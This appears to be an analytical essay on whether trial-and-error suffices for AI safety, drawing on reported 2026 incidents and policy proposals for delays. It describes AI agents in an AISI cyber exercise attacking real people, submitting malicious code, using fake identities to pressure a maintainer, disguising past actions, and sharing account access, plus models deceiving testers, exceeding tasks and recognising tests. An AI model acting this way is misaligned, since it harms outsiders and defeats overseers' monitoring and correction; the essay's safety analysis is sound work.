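In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that trial and error usually works. He argues that if it works for AI, people will probably survive, because engineers will notice problems and fix them. He therefore thinks catastrophe is most likely where trial and error fails, and he wants safety researchers to focus on those cases.

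Trial and error can fail if AI improves so quickly that the first serious failure leaves no chance of a second attempt. It can also fail if a system deceives people by behaving well while they can still correct it and changing its behaviour once they can't. Wentworth also describes failures that require neither rapid progress nor deception. People may not know what to check. For example, a team might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator, receive a design that works, and discover only later that anyone can turn it into a bomb. Training on human ratings can also teach a model to conceal its faults, because raters don't penalise the faults they miss.

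Slower progress helps with some of these problems more than others. Suppose each round of testing has a 20% chance of revealing a flaw. Two rounds would reveal it 36% of the time and ten rounds 89% of the time, so a delay that allows eight more rounds would help a lot. But if the model hides the flaw whenever people test it, no number of rounds will reveal it. Extra time would then help only if researchers used it to invent a better test.

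Wentworth's argument identifies which cases would be dangerous but doesn't establish how likely they are. Events in 2026 provide some evidence, because AI systems misbehaved in ways that people eventually noticed.

### The July incident

The clearest example happened at AISI itself. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a security challenge in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

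In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of the model's 43. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

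In some ways this was the kind of small failure Narayanan hopes for. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, told the public what had happened a week later, and has since tightened its controls.

But the warning depended heavily on luck. The agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, but AISI did not notice until 28 July, when one of them used the anonymity network Tor and triggered a general security alarm. Nobody was monitoring the runs. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding, and that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" when better models made open internet access riskier. A more capable agent might have written more convincing code and avoided Tor.

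The incident also weakens the claim that risk arises at deployment. AISI, a government body whose job is safety, was testing the model in a form the public could not buy. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting a model to the internet is a kind of deployment. That would preserve the claim, but it would also mean that deployment can start before release, when customers and most regulators can't see it.

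### Was the model simply mistaken?

Mythos 5 had described the people it attacked as simulated "personas", so it may have sincerely believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this possibility for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, an agent writes summaries of its earlier work to read later. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

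After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Ignorance therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model finds poor excuses for whatever completes the task. For instance, it often treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

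Six of the seven models in this experiment often carried out attacks that they described as harmful in their own answers, so the problem was not confined to one company. The success of the plain prohibition gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect ordinary controls to work without perfect alignment. But three failures in 25 is far too many for an agent with access to real systems. People would also have to foresee every action that needs prohibiting, and AISI had not thought to forbid deceiving strangers.

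Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 was the exception among the seven. Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have improved partly because it more often recognises that someone might be testing its alignment. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. This is a mild version of Wentworth's problem. As models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour in a test becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Bad behaviour is still informative, and the researchers recommend taking it seriously even when a model has written that it thinks the setting is simulated.

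### Safety testing as a slow loop

Running a safety test can be quick. If a model misbehaves in nine runs out of 43, testers need only 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and they can do them all at once. Noticing the behaviour, explaining it and changing the system take much longer.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October, about nine weeks later. AISI (2026) published a summary of its alignment investigation on 23 October, nearly three months after the alarm.

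Detection can take longer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The company found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and announced them on 30 July. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic found it only in August because the search had left out some of the transcripts. If anyone had found and disclosed it in January, AISI would have had about six months to reconsider its own use of the open internet.

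Meanwhile, capabilities were growing quickly. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Only three months earlier, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months. If people take *L* months to learn and apply a lesson, and task length doubles every *D* months, then models can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long by the time they finish:

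| Time to learn and respond | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 2.35 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 weeks (AISI's pause) | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 3 months (AISI's investigation) | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| 7 months (the January case) | 1.8× | 2.8× | 7.9× |

The last column shows what would happen if the February pace doubled. Task length is only one measure of capability and doesn't translate directly into danger, but the table shows why a response time that was once acceptable can become too slow. On 30 November, AISI's *Technical primer* warned that if AI research speeds up, it could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. AISI also sees reasons why progress might slow, but when an incident takes seven months to find, the response is already too slow.

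AI can speed up some safety work too. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. People spending five minutes on each of those would have needed almost 400 working years. The search found the four known cases and no others as serious.

This speed is useful only if the AI reviewer recognises misconduct. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor for checking transcripts afterwards would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Other safety questions still require people and calendar time, as the biology trial with novices did.

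### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's tests caught a problem before release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In testing, however, the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

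This delay came from OpenAI's decision to hold back a working model, not from slow real-world feedback. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits the company for this decision and for earlier ones to pause development over similar concerns. But he argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public, since a company that sets the standard can also lower it.

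Cancelling the release also gave only limited protection. By the end of November, testers were using OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited perhaps two months for a better model. Cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model for its own research, where Cotra expects danger to build up. The decision to cancel was probably easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had a strong product to sell. A company falling behind would find it harder to wait.

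Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition often makes companies careless, as it did in meatpacking, mining and the early steamboat business. They argue that those races ended when regulators penalised companies for poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been the most careful and the most successful, while Cruise and Uber's more aggressive projects failed. They think safety helped cause this pattern, though they compare only four companies. A car crash is public, and investigators can trace it to the manufacturer, but if a company neglects safety in AI research inside its own data centre, outsiders may not learn of it until something serious happens. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which governments might want to compete in rather than regulate.

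### Delays by nature and by choice

Competition also shortens natural delays. Slow feedback costs companies money, so they pay for larger car fleets, recordings of workers and laboratory robots to get it faster, and nobody is responsible for preserving delays that arose by accident.

| Source of delay | Who controls it | Can people extend it until a danger is fixed? | Does it slow the dangerous activity? |
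| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting to see how patients respond to a drug | Mostly nature, though regulators choose the evidence | Yes, but only for medicines | No, because attackers don't need trials |
| Learning laboratory skills | Nobody directly | No, and better AI advice may shorten it | For novices, but not for trained scientists |
| Shortage of chips | Manufacturers, and governments through export controls | To some extent | Yes, but it can slow safety research too |
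| A company withholding a model | The company | Yes, if it can resist competitors | For public use, but not necessarily inside the company |
| A legal limit on AI development | Governments | Yes, if they can enforce it | Yes |

A deliberate delay has the advantage that people can make it depend on safety. A natural delay ends when somebody finds a way around it, even if the danger remains, whereas Christiano's pause would last until alignment and security had improved. The GovAI paper proposes several measures of this kind, including limiting how fast capabilities can grow and requiring companies to meet safety standards before they continue development. It also proposes giving governments a way to shut down high-stakes experiments.

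Natural delays also have the advantage that nobody has to enforce them. A company that breaks a promise or a country that cheats on a treaty still can't make a patient's tumour respond sooner. A speed limit in one country would leave foreign competitors free to continue, so GovAI also calls for international agreements and ways to verify them. Regulators would need a reliable measure of capability too, but a model that recognises tests could score below its true ability.

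A delay also has to slow capabilities more than safety work. If task length doubles every 4.7 months and AISI needs nine weeks to respond to each incident, it can respond to about two per doubling, handling them one at a time. If a delay lengthened the doubling time to a year, AISI could respond to nearly six. A shortage of chips might achieve less, because safety researchers also need computing power to run and study models. If the shortage slowed AISI's responses in the same proportion, it would still respond to only about two incidents per doubling. A government could instead limit the largest training runs without restricting the chips used for safety testing.
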